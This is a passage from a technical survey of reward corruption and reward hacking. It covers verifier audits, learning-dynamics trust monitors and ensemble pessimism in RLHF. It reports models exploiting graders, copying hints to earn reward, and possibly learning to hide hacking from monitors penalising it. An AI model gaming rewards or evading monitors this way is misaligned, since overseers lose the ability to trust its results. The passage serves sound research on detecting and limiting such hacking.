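| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If at most $q$ observers are corrupt, any group of more than $2q$ includes at least $q+1$ correct ones. These all agree and outnumber the corrupt ones, so the agent can identify the true reward. Detecting corruption takes only $q+1$ observers. At least one of them must be correct, so they can all agree only if all are correct, and any disagreement means at least one is corrupt.

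In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received every available reading in every state. The expected time is at most $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart, taking the quickest route. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, $D$ is 8 and the bound is about $7.6 \times 10^{16}$ steps. An agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer, but the theorem guarantees only that the time is finite.

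Theorem 20 shows that the CR agent's regret per step falls to zero under the conditions of Theorem 19. The CR agent is the Bayesian agent that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward, and with ordinary feedback its worst-case regret could be almost as high as possible. The proof compares it with a policy that first learns the true rewards and then runs a standard low-regret algorithm, which does well in every world of the class. If the CR agent kept losing reward in even one world with positive prior probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed that policy's. This is impossible because the CR agent minimises expected regret under its prior.

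Decoupled feedback also means that the agent's confidence can reflect whether a sensor is faulty. The agent's history now includes any conflict between the kitchen's reading and the shower's, so a posterior based on both can widen when the shower's sensor is faulty and stay narrow when it works.

Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare several sources of feedback. In one form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of a situation. This feedback can meet the condition through safe states, because the person can evaluate the shower while the robot is back in the lab. An agent that learns values from stories can meet it by getting evidence about each state from many others, since it can hear stories in many places and they can describe any state. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward by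 watching a person who knows it, is a borderline case because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one example, an agent always sees the person choose to stay in a particular state, but it gets no evidence from elsewhere to tell whether the person likes that state or the agent misperceives people there.

### Corruption that stands out from its neighbours

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* works without a second observer by using knowledge of how the true reward varies. The designer supplies a distance $d(x,y)$ between states, and the true reward $R$ must be smooth with respect to it:

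$$|R(x) - R(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

If two observed rewards differ by more than the distance between their states, at least one of them is corrupt. The paper calls this a violation. It also assumes that corrupt states are "spiky", meaning that each has more violations with uncorrupted states alone than any uncorrupted state has with all states together. Violations can be measured by their number or by their total size. The detection algorithm then has four steps:

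1. Measure each state's violations against all other states.
2. Sort the states from most violations to fewest.
3. Go down the list, measuring each state's violations again but ignoring states already flagged as corrupt. Flag the state if any violations remain.
4. Stop at the first state with none.

The experimenters tested this on a five-by-five grid called Corners. The goal in the top left has a reward of 10, and the true reward falls by 1 with each layer of cells around it, down to 6. The top right and bottom left corners are corrupt and show a reward of 11 instead of 6. Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between cells. Each corrupt corner has violations with eight uncorrupted cells, while no uncorrupted cell has more than two in total. The algorithm therefore flags both corners first, finds no violations at the next cell and stops.

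Smoothness also limits what a flagged state can be worth. Using only the unflagged states $y$, the bounds are

$$\text{lb}(x) = \max_y\,[R(y) - d(x,y)], \qquad \text{ub}(x) = \min_y\,[R(y) + d(x,y)]$$

For each corrupt corner, the lower bound is 6, which is the true reward, and the upper bound is 7. An agent that optimises the upper bounds has expected regret of at most the expected sum of $\text{ub}(x)-\text{lb}(x)$ along its path, taking the worst case if several policies are optimal. The two bounds are equal at uncorrupted states, so in Corners only visits to the corrupt corners add to this sum, by at most 1 each. In a contrived world, this limit on regret can be as large as the gap between the best and worst possible totals. An agent that optimises the lower bounds is guaranteed to find an optimal policy if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state.

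In the experiments, PPO trained on the observed reward went straight to a corrupt corner and averaged an observed return of 73 but a true return of 48. When the experimenters added detection and replaced flagged rewards with lower bounds, both returns averaged 64, the same as for PPO trained on the true reward. This took 57,000 episodes instead of 31,410. A second grid had corrupt cells on the best route to the goal, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the agent again reached 64, in 94,380 episodes instead of 45,310.

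Smooth corruption would pass this test. Suppose a fault mirrors the Corners rewards from left to right, so that the top right corner shows 10 and the readings fall by 1 with each layer around it. No two readings differ by more than the distance between their cells, so the algorithm flags nothing, and the agent heads for a corner whose true reward is 6. The lagoon rewards in the boat race might also pass, because the boat earned them from ordinary targets and each one could look normal on its own.

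The test can also reject a correct reward. In the teaching grid described earlier, the goal has a reward of 10 and the cells next to it have a reward of −0.1. With a distance of 1 per cell, the algorithm would flag the goal. Raising the distance to about 10 per cell would let the goal pass, but then a faulty cell with an observed reward of 9 among ordinary cells would pass too.

### Limiting the damage without detecting it

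Everitt and colleagues describe a quantilising agent that explores until it has visited every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. The agent does not try to identify corrupt states, but the random choice protects it if most high-reward states are uncorrupted.

The simple version makes the same assumptions that failed to help the CR agent, including that high rewards are common, so at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ states qualify. At worst, $q$ of these are corrupt and worth nothing, while the others are worth at least $\delta$, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

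$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits regret per step to

$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, this is about 0.06. With one in 25 it is 0.36.

Everitt and colleagues tried quantilisation on the small grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent's average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. With one goal tile, the average was 0.378 at $\delta = 0.2$ but only 0.049 at $\delta = 0.8$. Choosing evenly between one goal tile and one corrupt tile should give about 0.45, so the agent did worse than expected from the rule alone, especially at the higher threshold. The bound doesn't apply here because most tiles on this grid give a reward of only 0.1.

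Results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for four goal tiles at $\delta = 0.2$. Some agents still picked the corrupt tile and had no way to detect that it was corrupt. The kind of randomness also matters, because if many actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up there, whereas a quantilising agent counts that state only once.

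### Audited answers

When a language model trains against a verifier, the verifier is usually the only source of information about whether the model's answers are correct. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a limit for this setting like the one Everitt and colleagues proved for states. The training record has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, even if it includes every answer, score, probability and gradient. As a remedy, they propose auditing some of the accepted answers by obtaining a trusted label for whether each is correct.

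The experimenters tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve output digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The experimenters had already taught the model to copy hints some of the time. At the start of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 69.5 percent of the model's answers, and 30.5 percent were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent, and 2.2 percent were correct.

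In other runs, Moya and colleagues used the audits to estimate which parameter changes would make wrong accepted answers more likely, and adjusted each update to avoid those changes. They designed this correction to avoid lowering the overall acceptance rate. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers, an average of 72 per run, raised final correctness to 95.2 percent. Auditing all of them, about 293 per run, raised it to 97.2 percent. The audit labels were perfect, and every accepted answer had a chance of being audited. In a separate simulation where a fixed set of audits covered only a small share of the errors, many errors remained.

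Detecting a faulty reward takes fewer labels than correcting it. If a share $h$ of accepted answers is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer in $n$ random audits is $1-(1-h)^n$.

| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Audits for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 56 percent | 4 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The first row matches the start of Moya and colleagues' experiment, so four audits would probably have exposed the faulty verifier before training made the problem worse. A rare exploit is much harder to find at the start, even though training may later make it common.

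*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives an example of such an audit. A model learned to produce counterexamples to mathematical claims, and programs written by another model checked them. One of the paper's authors independently judged 177 outputs, 101 of them accepted and 76 rejected, and traced no case to a faulty verifier. This is evidence against common faults, but if the 101 accepted outputs were a random sample, finding no faults among them would still be consistent with a fault rate of nearly 3 percent.

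Measuring how well a model's confidence is calibrated takes more labels than finding one mistake. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that when a model's error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the calibration gap to be checked is of similar size, the number of labels required grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A tenfold fall in the error rate therefore raises this minimum a hundredfold. Choosing which labels to check first can reduce the number of checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method that prioritizes labels with a large effect on the final result and lets the auditor stop once the estimate is precise enough.

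### Held-out tests and second graders

For programming tasks, extra tests can provide a check that takes fewer resources. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used problems with about three original tests each and a larger suite of about 105 tests per problem. Before any training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from a small language model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted where the original tests would reward failing code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

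The warning did not predict much damage, however. After 400 training steps, models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on held-out problems than models trained on the extra tests. The extra tests were also fallible. Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded solutions that had failed them and confirmed only about 48 percent as wrong.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program lists the features of the request that determined the decision. Before training, the researchers used prepared explanations for 60 requests to measure how often each of several faulty verifiers gave the worse of two explanations the higher score.

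One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It scored the worse explanation higher 20.8 percent of the time, because citing every feature is always sufficient and the verifier did not penalize unnecessary ones. It also scored explanations too highly on average. As expected, when a model was trained against it, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one typical late explanation, the model cited eight features when three were sufficient. In all ten replication runs, models trained against this verifier ended with a lower true reward than models trained on the exact verifier, although the size of the gap varied.

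The rate of wrong preferences did not predict harm by itself. A verifier that checked only the stated decision did no better than chance at choosing between explanations, yet the true reward fell only to 0.714. The model reached the maximum score almost immediately, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues needed a short trial run as well as the audit to predict this.

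A second grader is useful only if it has evidence about the fault. In a test in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged whether an agent had exploited the grading system. It saw the task, the agent's actions and the outcome, but not records of what had happened on the host machine or how the grader had produced its score. Across 40 cases its accuracy was 36.4 percent, worse than guessing. It missed 65 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs. The grader's source code can show which attempts would affect the score, and the outcome record can show whether an attempt succeeded.

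*HackTrace* (2026) warns that a model penalised by such a monitor during training can learn to hide the behaviour from it.

### When observers share an error

Theorem 19 requires a limit on the number of corrupt observers, and a single shared error can corrupt enough of them to exceed it. If the kitchen and the hall both get their readings from a person who wrongly thinks the shower is useful, the majority vote will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that if every observer is corrupt in a consistent way, the agent cannot distinguish this from a world with no corruption.

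A majority vote is also less reliable when graders share only some of their errors. Suppose three graders mark answers right or wrong, and each is mistaken on 10 percent of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three misjudge the same 5 percent and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time. Adding more graders who misjudge that same 5 percent cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5 percent. Comparing the graders' marks doesn't reveal the shared errors either, because all the graders give the same wrong mark.

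Language models may be especially poor at catching their own mistakes. In an exploratory test of two leading models, Zhang found them weak at recognising which of their own accepted programs were wrong. Even the best reader did far worse on these errors than on those of a weaker model. The test covered only two models and one set of programming problems, so it cannot establish a general rule, but it shows why a second grader's record on a weaker model's errors may not predict how well it catches a stronger model's.

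Human experts can also be wrong, and they can share the verifier's errors. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* acknowledges that its guarantees treat expert labels as the truth. An auditor who relies on the same mistaken reference solution as the verifier will approve the same wrong answers. More such audits would make the estimated error rate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

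## The view that learning dynamics reveal a bad reward

Audits, held-out tests and second graders all use evidence from outside the agent, which takes extra work to collect. Using the agent's own training record would take less work. Suppose the house robot has a working reward sensor in the kitchen, while its sensor in the hall returns random numbers. In the kitchen, successive updates agree, and the robot soon settles on what to do. In the hall, the readings favour different actions at different times, so the robot's preferences keep changing. The robot's policy therefore develops differently in the two rooms, even though the robot doesn't know which sensor is broken.

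Learning dynamics might reveal a bad reward because real faults may often disturb learning in ways that genuine rewards do not, and many updates together may expose a disturbance that no single reward would. The inverted-twin argument does not rule this out, since it covers only worlds that produce identical histories. Zhang and colleagues, who develop the idea most fully, argue that a learner facing unreliable feedback has to decide whether to learn from an experience at all, and that how its policy has been changing is evidence for that decision.

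### The Monitor–Trust–Regulator framework

Their framework, Monitor–Trust–Regulator, adds a second, slower loop to an ordinary learning algorithm. The version they built for reinforcement learning, called self-diagnosis, has four steps:

1. Record how the policy behaves in the states the agent has visited over the last 50 updates, and compute three descriptors. Policy drift is how far the action probabilities move between updates. Action consensus is how consistently the same action stays the favourite. Entropy variance is how much the policy's entropy fluctuates.
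2. Every 1,000 environment steps, fit a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to the descriptors. This divides the agent's experiences into a stable group and an unstable one.
3. Give each experience $u$ a trust weight $w(u)$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fitted probability that it belongs to the stable group.
4. Multiply the experience's contribution to the next update by that weight.

Let $\theta$ stand for the agent's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $L$ for the loss that training reduces. Experience $u$ then changes the parameters by

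$$\Delta\theta = -\,w(u)\,\eta\,\nabla L(u)$$

An experience with a weight of 0.2 has one-fifth of its usual effect. Every experience starts with a weight of 1, and the agent can restore trust it has withdrawn. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the agent recalculates trust. Frequent recalculation made the weights follow short-term fluctuations, and infrequent recalculation made them slow to react to changes in the feedback's reliability.

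The designers decide in advance which group from the clustering in step 2 to trust, by assuming that stable learning goes with reliable experience. The test for spiky corruption relied on smoothness in the same way. The fit also returns two groups whatever the data, so trust is relative. The experiences with the least stable learning lose weight and the most stable ones keep theirs, even if every reward is genuine or every reward is corrupt.

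### How trust responded to corruption

The main experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalized for effort. Zhang and colleagues trained it with PPO plus self-diagnosis and tracked the average trust weight under three kinds of faulty reward.

| Fault | What the agent observed | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement in mid-training | From 30 to 70 percent of the way through, 30 percent of rewards became random values between −1 and 1 | Fell, levelled off, then recovered when the fault ended |
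| Unbiased noise | Each reward had a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 | Built up gradually to a moderate level |
| Early inversion | For the first 30 percent of training, every reward had its sign reversed | Low at first, then rose once correct rewards returned |

The result for unbiased noise is encouraging, because a monitor that only measured noise would have kept trust low throughout. The recovery after the mid-training fault also shows that trust can rise again after it falls. But because that fault came mid-training, the agent had a period of correct rewards to compare with. A legitimate change in the task could also disturb learning in the same way, as when the point moves to the other button in Nik Khah's game.

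Early inversion comes closest to a deceptive reward, since it rewards the robot for running backwards. However, any policy changes quickly at the start of training, and trust also had to build up in the run with unbiased noise, which contained no misleading reward. The paper shows no run with correct rewards from the beginning, so some of the early distrust may reflect an untrained policy. Also, a designer who wanted the robot to run backwards and spend energy would supply the same rewards, and the agent would trust them to the same degree.

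### What self-diagnosis did for performance

Zhang and colleagues then compared final performance with and without self-diagnosis.

| Corruption | Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of rewards replaced at random | PPO | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| | PPO with self-diagnosis | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |
| | PPO with policy drift as the only descriptor | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
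| Random replacement in one region of states | PPO | 1054.0 | 181.6 | not reported |
| | PPO with self-diagnosis | 1914.3 | 158.4 | not reported |

The first comparison is weak evidence. It averages five training runs that differ only in their random starting point, and the gain is 49.8. If the standard deviations describe the spread between runs, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{136.6^2 + 103.3^2}{5}} \approx 77$$

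so a gain of this size could easily arise by chance. (The paper is unclear about what the deviations measure. It describes two different ways of calculating them for two tables, but both tables contain the same numbers.) The improvement in the worst case is larger, but a single run determines it. Policy drift alone gave a better worst case than the fuller set of descriptors, so the ablation offers little support for the added entropy signal.

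Random replacement is also a mild kind of corruption. If the true reward is $r$ and the random values average $c$, the observed reward averages $0.7r + 0.3c$. Every HalfCheetah episode has the same length, so the second term adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. The agent only needs more data to find that policy, though self-diagnosis may help it learn despite the noise.

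The second comparison is harder to dismiss. The fault affected only states where one coordinate exceeded a threshold, and self-diagnosis raised the mean return by 82 percent. A local fault can change which behaviour looks best. If $c$ is 0, a state in the faulty region with a true reward of 5 appears worth 3.5 on average, less than an ordinary state worth 4. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their fault had this effect. It did give the monitor something to detect, because rewards in the affected region varied at random.

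Neither comparison includes an uncorrupted reward. Trust weights below 1 also make updates smaller, which can stabilise PPO even when the reward is correct. A run with correct rewards would show how much of the gain comes from smaller updates, as would a run that shuffled the same weights among the experiences. Shuffling would keep the average update size but remove any information about reliability.

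*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) provides independent support for handling random faults from inside the learner. It tests a method that gates each update using how surprising the agent's actions were and whether they turned out better or worse than expected. When 1 percent of episode rewards were replaced with coin flips, the gated learner reached a substantially lower error than every baseline. These faults were also random, and the result shows only that the agent can learn despite them.

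### The label-flip study

Zhang and colleagues also tested a consistent fault in supervised learning. They trained a small network to sort images into ten classes over 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps, they relabelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, then restored the correct labels. At each step they recorded the average entropy of the network's predictions, but did not use it to change the training.

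The network recovered to about 98 percent accuracy on correctly labelled images. Entropy fell quickly during the mislabelled phase and stayed low afterwards. When used as a risk score for each training step, entropy separated the mislabelled phase from the correct one with an AUROC of 0.81. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early mistakes continue to affect a network's confidence even after its accuracy recovers, an effect they call epistemic lock-in.

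The AUROC of 0.81 may partly reflect the difference between early and late training. The mislabelled steps were the first 30 percent of training, and an untrained network is uncertain about everything. With ten equally likely classes, entropy starts at about 2.3 in natural-log units and falls as the network learns, whether its labels are right or wrong. If entropy fell at every step of a run with correct labels throughout, it would separate the first 30 percent of steps from the rest with an AUROC of 1.

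The paper doesn't report a control network trained on correct labels throughout, which would show whether the entropy signal reflects mislabelling. If the control's entropy separated the same two periods equally well, the signal would not be evidence of mislabelling. The lack of a control also weakens the case for lock-in, because a healthy network that classifies 98 percent of images correctly should have low entropy too.

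Early in the run, the network became more certain even though the labels were systematically wrong, because consistently wrong labels are as easy to fit as consistently correct ones. Its certainty would have had to fall to be a useful warning.

### Trust based on value errors

A related method monitors how well the agent predicts returns, using a quantity called Value Prediction Error Stability (VPES). Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, define it as the variance of recent TD errors:

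$$\text{VPES}_t = \text{Var}(\delta_{t-k},\dots,\delta_t)$$

The agent keeps a running average of this variance, along with a single trust value $\tau$ for its whole learning process. Trust rises by 0.02 if the latest variance is below the average and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The learning rate is scaled by trust. When trust is below a set level, a safeguard prevents the agent from learning faster than its base rate.

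Trust is easier to lose than to regain. Ten bad iterations take it from 1 to 0.5, and it takes 25 good ones to restore it. For trust to hold steady over a long period, the share $p$ of good iterations must satisfy

$$0.02p = 0.05(1-p)$$

which gives about 71 percent. An agent whose error variance merely hovers around a constant level will be below its average about half the time, and will lose 0.015 of trust per iteration. Keeping full trust requires variance that falls most of the time.

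To test the method, the experimenters added random noise between −10 and 10 to half of HalfCheetah's rewards. They trained five runs of each method for 120,000 steps. All the methods already gave less weight to samples with high TD variance, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trust mechanism.

| Method | Mean final return | Standard deviation | Worst run | Runs that failed late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
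| No trust mechanism | −6.30 | 6.21 | −15.90 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate adapted to gradients | 29.50 | 57.02 | −6.81 | 2 of 5 |
| Trust that can only fall | −43.91 | 113.13 | −242.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Trust that can recover | 61.59 | 104.72 | −26.29 | 1 of 5 |

The paper describes the last column as a 50 percent reduction in failures over the strongest baseline, a difference of one run. It also presents the method as protection against extreme failure, but the method's worst run was worse than those of the adaptive learning rate and the agent with no trust mechanism. The paper reports the average of the worst 20 percent of runs, which is a single run when there are only five. In a separate comparison under steady noise, agents without the mechanism averaged 127.41 and those with a strong version of it averaged 88.52. When the share of noisy rewards rose from 20 to 60 percent during training, the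 strong version averaged slightly higher, 21.39 against 18.63, and its worst run ended near zero, compared with −41.69 without the mechanism.

The explanation for why trust should fall faster than it recovers is also doubtful. Agents whose trust rose and fell by 0.03 averaged 29.61, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute to trust collapsing and staying low. But given the same starting trust and the same sequence of variances, a rule that adds or subtracts 0.03 can never produce lower trust than one that adds 0.02 or subtracts 0.05. If trust did collapse under the symmetric rule, the two rules must have affected the agents' learning enough to change the variances.

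All this noise averages to zero, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. None of the runs tested a reward that was wrong in a consistent direction.

### A steady false reward

A simple calculation shows what a deceptive reward does to TD errors. Suppose an action ends the episode and has a true reward of 0, but a faulty sensor always returns 1. The agent's estimate starts at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1. Each update closes one-tenth of the gap, so after $n$ updates the TD error is

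$$\delta_n = (1-0.1)^n = 0.9^n$$

The error is 0.35 after ten updates and about 0.01 after 44. Over the last ten of those 44 updates, the variance of the errors is about 0.00002.

Now suppose another action gives a true reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Even after the agent has learned that this action is worth 0.5, each reward is 0.5 above or below the prediction. The TD errors therefore have a variance of 0.25, about 10,000 times as large as for the false reward, and more data will not reduce it. A detector that flagged high variance would flag this action instead of the one with the false reward.

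The VPES rule responds to trends in the variance, but the result is similar. Under the false reward, the variance falls at every step, so trust rises to 1 once the running average has caught up. Under the coin flip, the variance fluctuates around a constant level. If half the iterations fall below the average, trust drops from 1 to around 0 in about 67 iterations. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' safeguard applies only when trust is low, so an agent that trusts a false reward could learn from it faster than usual. A real agent pools errors from many states and actions, which would weaken the contrast, but a consistently corrupted state would still make the pooled errors less variable.

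Self-diagnosis has the same difficulty. An agent that always receives a reward of 1 for an action learns to prefer that action and then stops changing its policy. Drift approaches zero, consensus is complete and entropy settles, so the experience belongs in the stable group. Zhang and colleagues argue that a learner can converge stably on a wrong belief, but they use stability as a sign of reliability in their trust weight.

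*Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) proposes a finer breakdown of learning dynamics, using running averages of the trend, size and variance of changes in the error. One component is called "bias", but it comes from the agent's own errors, which measure distance from the observed reward. With the steady false reward, the change from one TD error to the next is about 0.001 after 44 updates and still shrinking, so all three averages tend towards zero.

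A defender of the view could reply that the moment of discovery matters more than the end state. When a boat that has been racing first finds the lagoon, its policy has to change a great deal, and a monitor might detect that change while there is still time to intervene. This is plausible for some runs, but a boat that discovers a faster racing line would also change its policy abruptly. To show that an abrupt change is evidence of corruption, an experimenter would have to compare agents that discover an exploit with agents that discover an honest improvement of similar size. Neither of these papers makes that comparison.

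Zhang and colleagues make no claim about fully adaptive adversaries, because in such cases the agent's internal dynamics may carry no usable information about credibility. The calculation above suggests that the same limit applies to a reward that doesn't adapt but is wrong in the same way every time, like the reward from the false sensor or the targets in the lagoon.

### Evidence from language models

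Training language models is a practical test of whether instability comes early enough to be a warning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching. The reward added a score for correct answers to a score for using the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for faults such as repeated searches and badly formed requests. The model could earn the second score without answering correctly.

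At step 500, the model answered an average of about 26.8 percent of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9 percent. Training did not collapse until step 1,302, when the model's outputs became excessively long. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416. An alarm that waited for the collapse would have come at least 302 steps late.

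An exploit that always works can stop a model from learning. If the verifier passes every answer to a question, no answer has an advantage over the others, so the rewards provide no learning signal. Verma recommends tracking how often this happens. The statistic shows that learning from the reward has stopped, but it is the same whether the model has mastered the task or learned to exploit a loophole.

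*Predictable GRPO* (2026) measures hacking by plotting progress on held-out questions against progress in the training reward. In a healthy run, the two rise together. With four answers per question, held-out progress lagged throughout for two of the models tested, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The lag is a useful signal, but detecting it requires questions outside the training set. If the same faulty verifier also graded those questions, an exploit that worked on both sets would raise both measures.

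Two other studies looked for evidence inside the model and found more useful signals than the stability measures. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) examined what models learn before they visibly exploit a reward. It measured a combined ability to assess whether an answer is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and reason about where correctness and acceptance differ. This ability emerged in stages before sustained hacking. Scores from direct probes forecast when hacking would begin and how severe it would become while visible hacking was still rare, early enough to serve as a warning. However, the probes measure what the model has learned about its grader, and a model could learn this without any instability in its training.

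In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used gradients instead. A response's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make that response more likely. The researchers calculated it for small added sets of parameters in five layers of the model, compressed it into a short vector, and sorted the vectors into two clusters. They hoped that answers reached by a shortcut would have different gradients from answers reached by reasoning, even if the written reasoning looked equally plausible.

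In the mathematics test, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The researchers identified hacking by replacing it with a wrong answer. If the model had been right with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one, it had relied on the hint. The gradient method detected hacking from the earliest saved models, well before it became dominant at about step 20. On programming problems it reached an F1 score of around 80 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a language model that read the reasoning. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that really were hacks with the share of hacks that the method flagged.)

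The method avoids one weakness of self-diagnosis, since it doesn't assume that the more stable group is the honest one. But it needs outside information to decide which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models made that decision by inspecting the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster. Detection also got worse once more than 90 percent of answers were hacks, because the clustering tended to divide the data into groups of similar size. A monitor that starts late may therefore miss hacking that already accounts for most of the answers.

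Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the scores to choose which answers to train on, which reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. But using a signal to steer training can change what it measures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that diagnostics come under optimisation pressure when they are used for early stopping or as part of the training loss. It also notes that the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point does not distinguish between kinds of movement, so a model learning the task can show as much drift as one learning to cheat.

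## The view that uncertainty can limit the damage

An agent can limit the damage from corrupt rewards without identifying them, by avoiding rewards it has little reason to trust. Suppose the house robot has collected 0.9 in the kitchen thousands of times, then visits the shower once and observes a reward of 1. If it stays in the kitchen, it loses 0.1 per step when the shower reading is correct, but gains 0.9 per step when the shower's true reward is 0. In this approach, which researchers call pessimism, the agent lowers its estimate of a reward according to how uncertain it is about that reward. Quantilisation, by contrast, ignores how uncertain the agent is about each state.

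Pessimism works only if corrupted rewards look uncertain. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from language models trained on human preferences.

### How optimising a reward model goes wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. A language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is the observed reward, and it only approximates what people want.

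In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward-model over-optimisation, in which further optimisation against a learned reward lowers the true reward. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

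The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

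The second curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also point out that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, picking answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. Either the noise did not meet these conditions, or the proxies also made systematic errors.

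Newer studies have found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) developed a law that includes the amount of preference data. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

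### Pessimism in formulas

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of $k$ reward models, whose scores for an answer are $R_1, \dots, R_k$. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

$$\bar R = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$$

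The mean isn't pessimistic, because one model that badly overrates an answer can still pull the mean up. The minimum protects the agent as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. The third rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, so it penalises disagreement among the models.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can replace the distribution of scores $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The agent uses the worst result the adversary can achieve:

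$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

As $\beta$ becomes very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

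Suppose five reward models score four answers, with $\beta = 2$ and therefore $\lambda = 0.25$.

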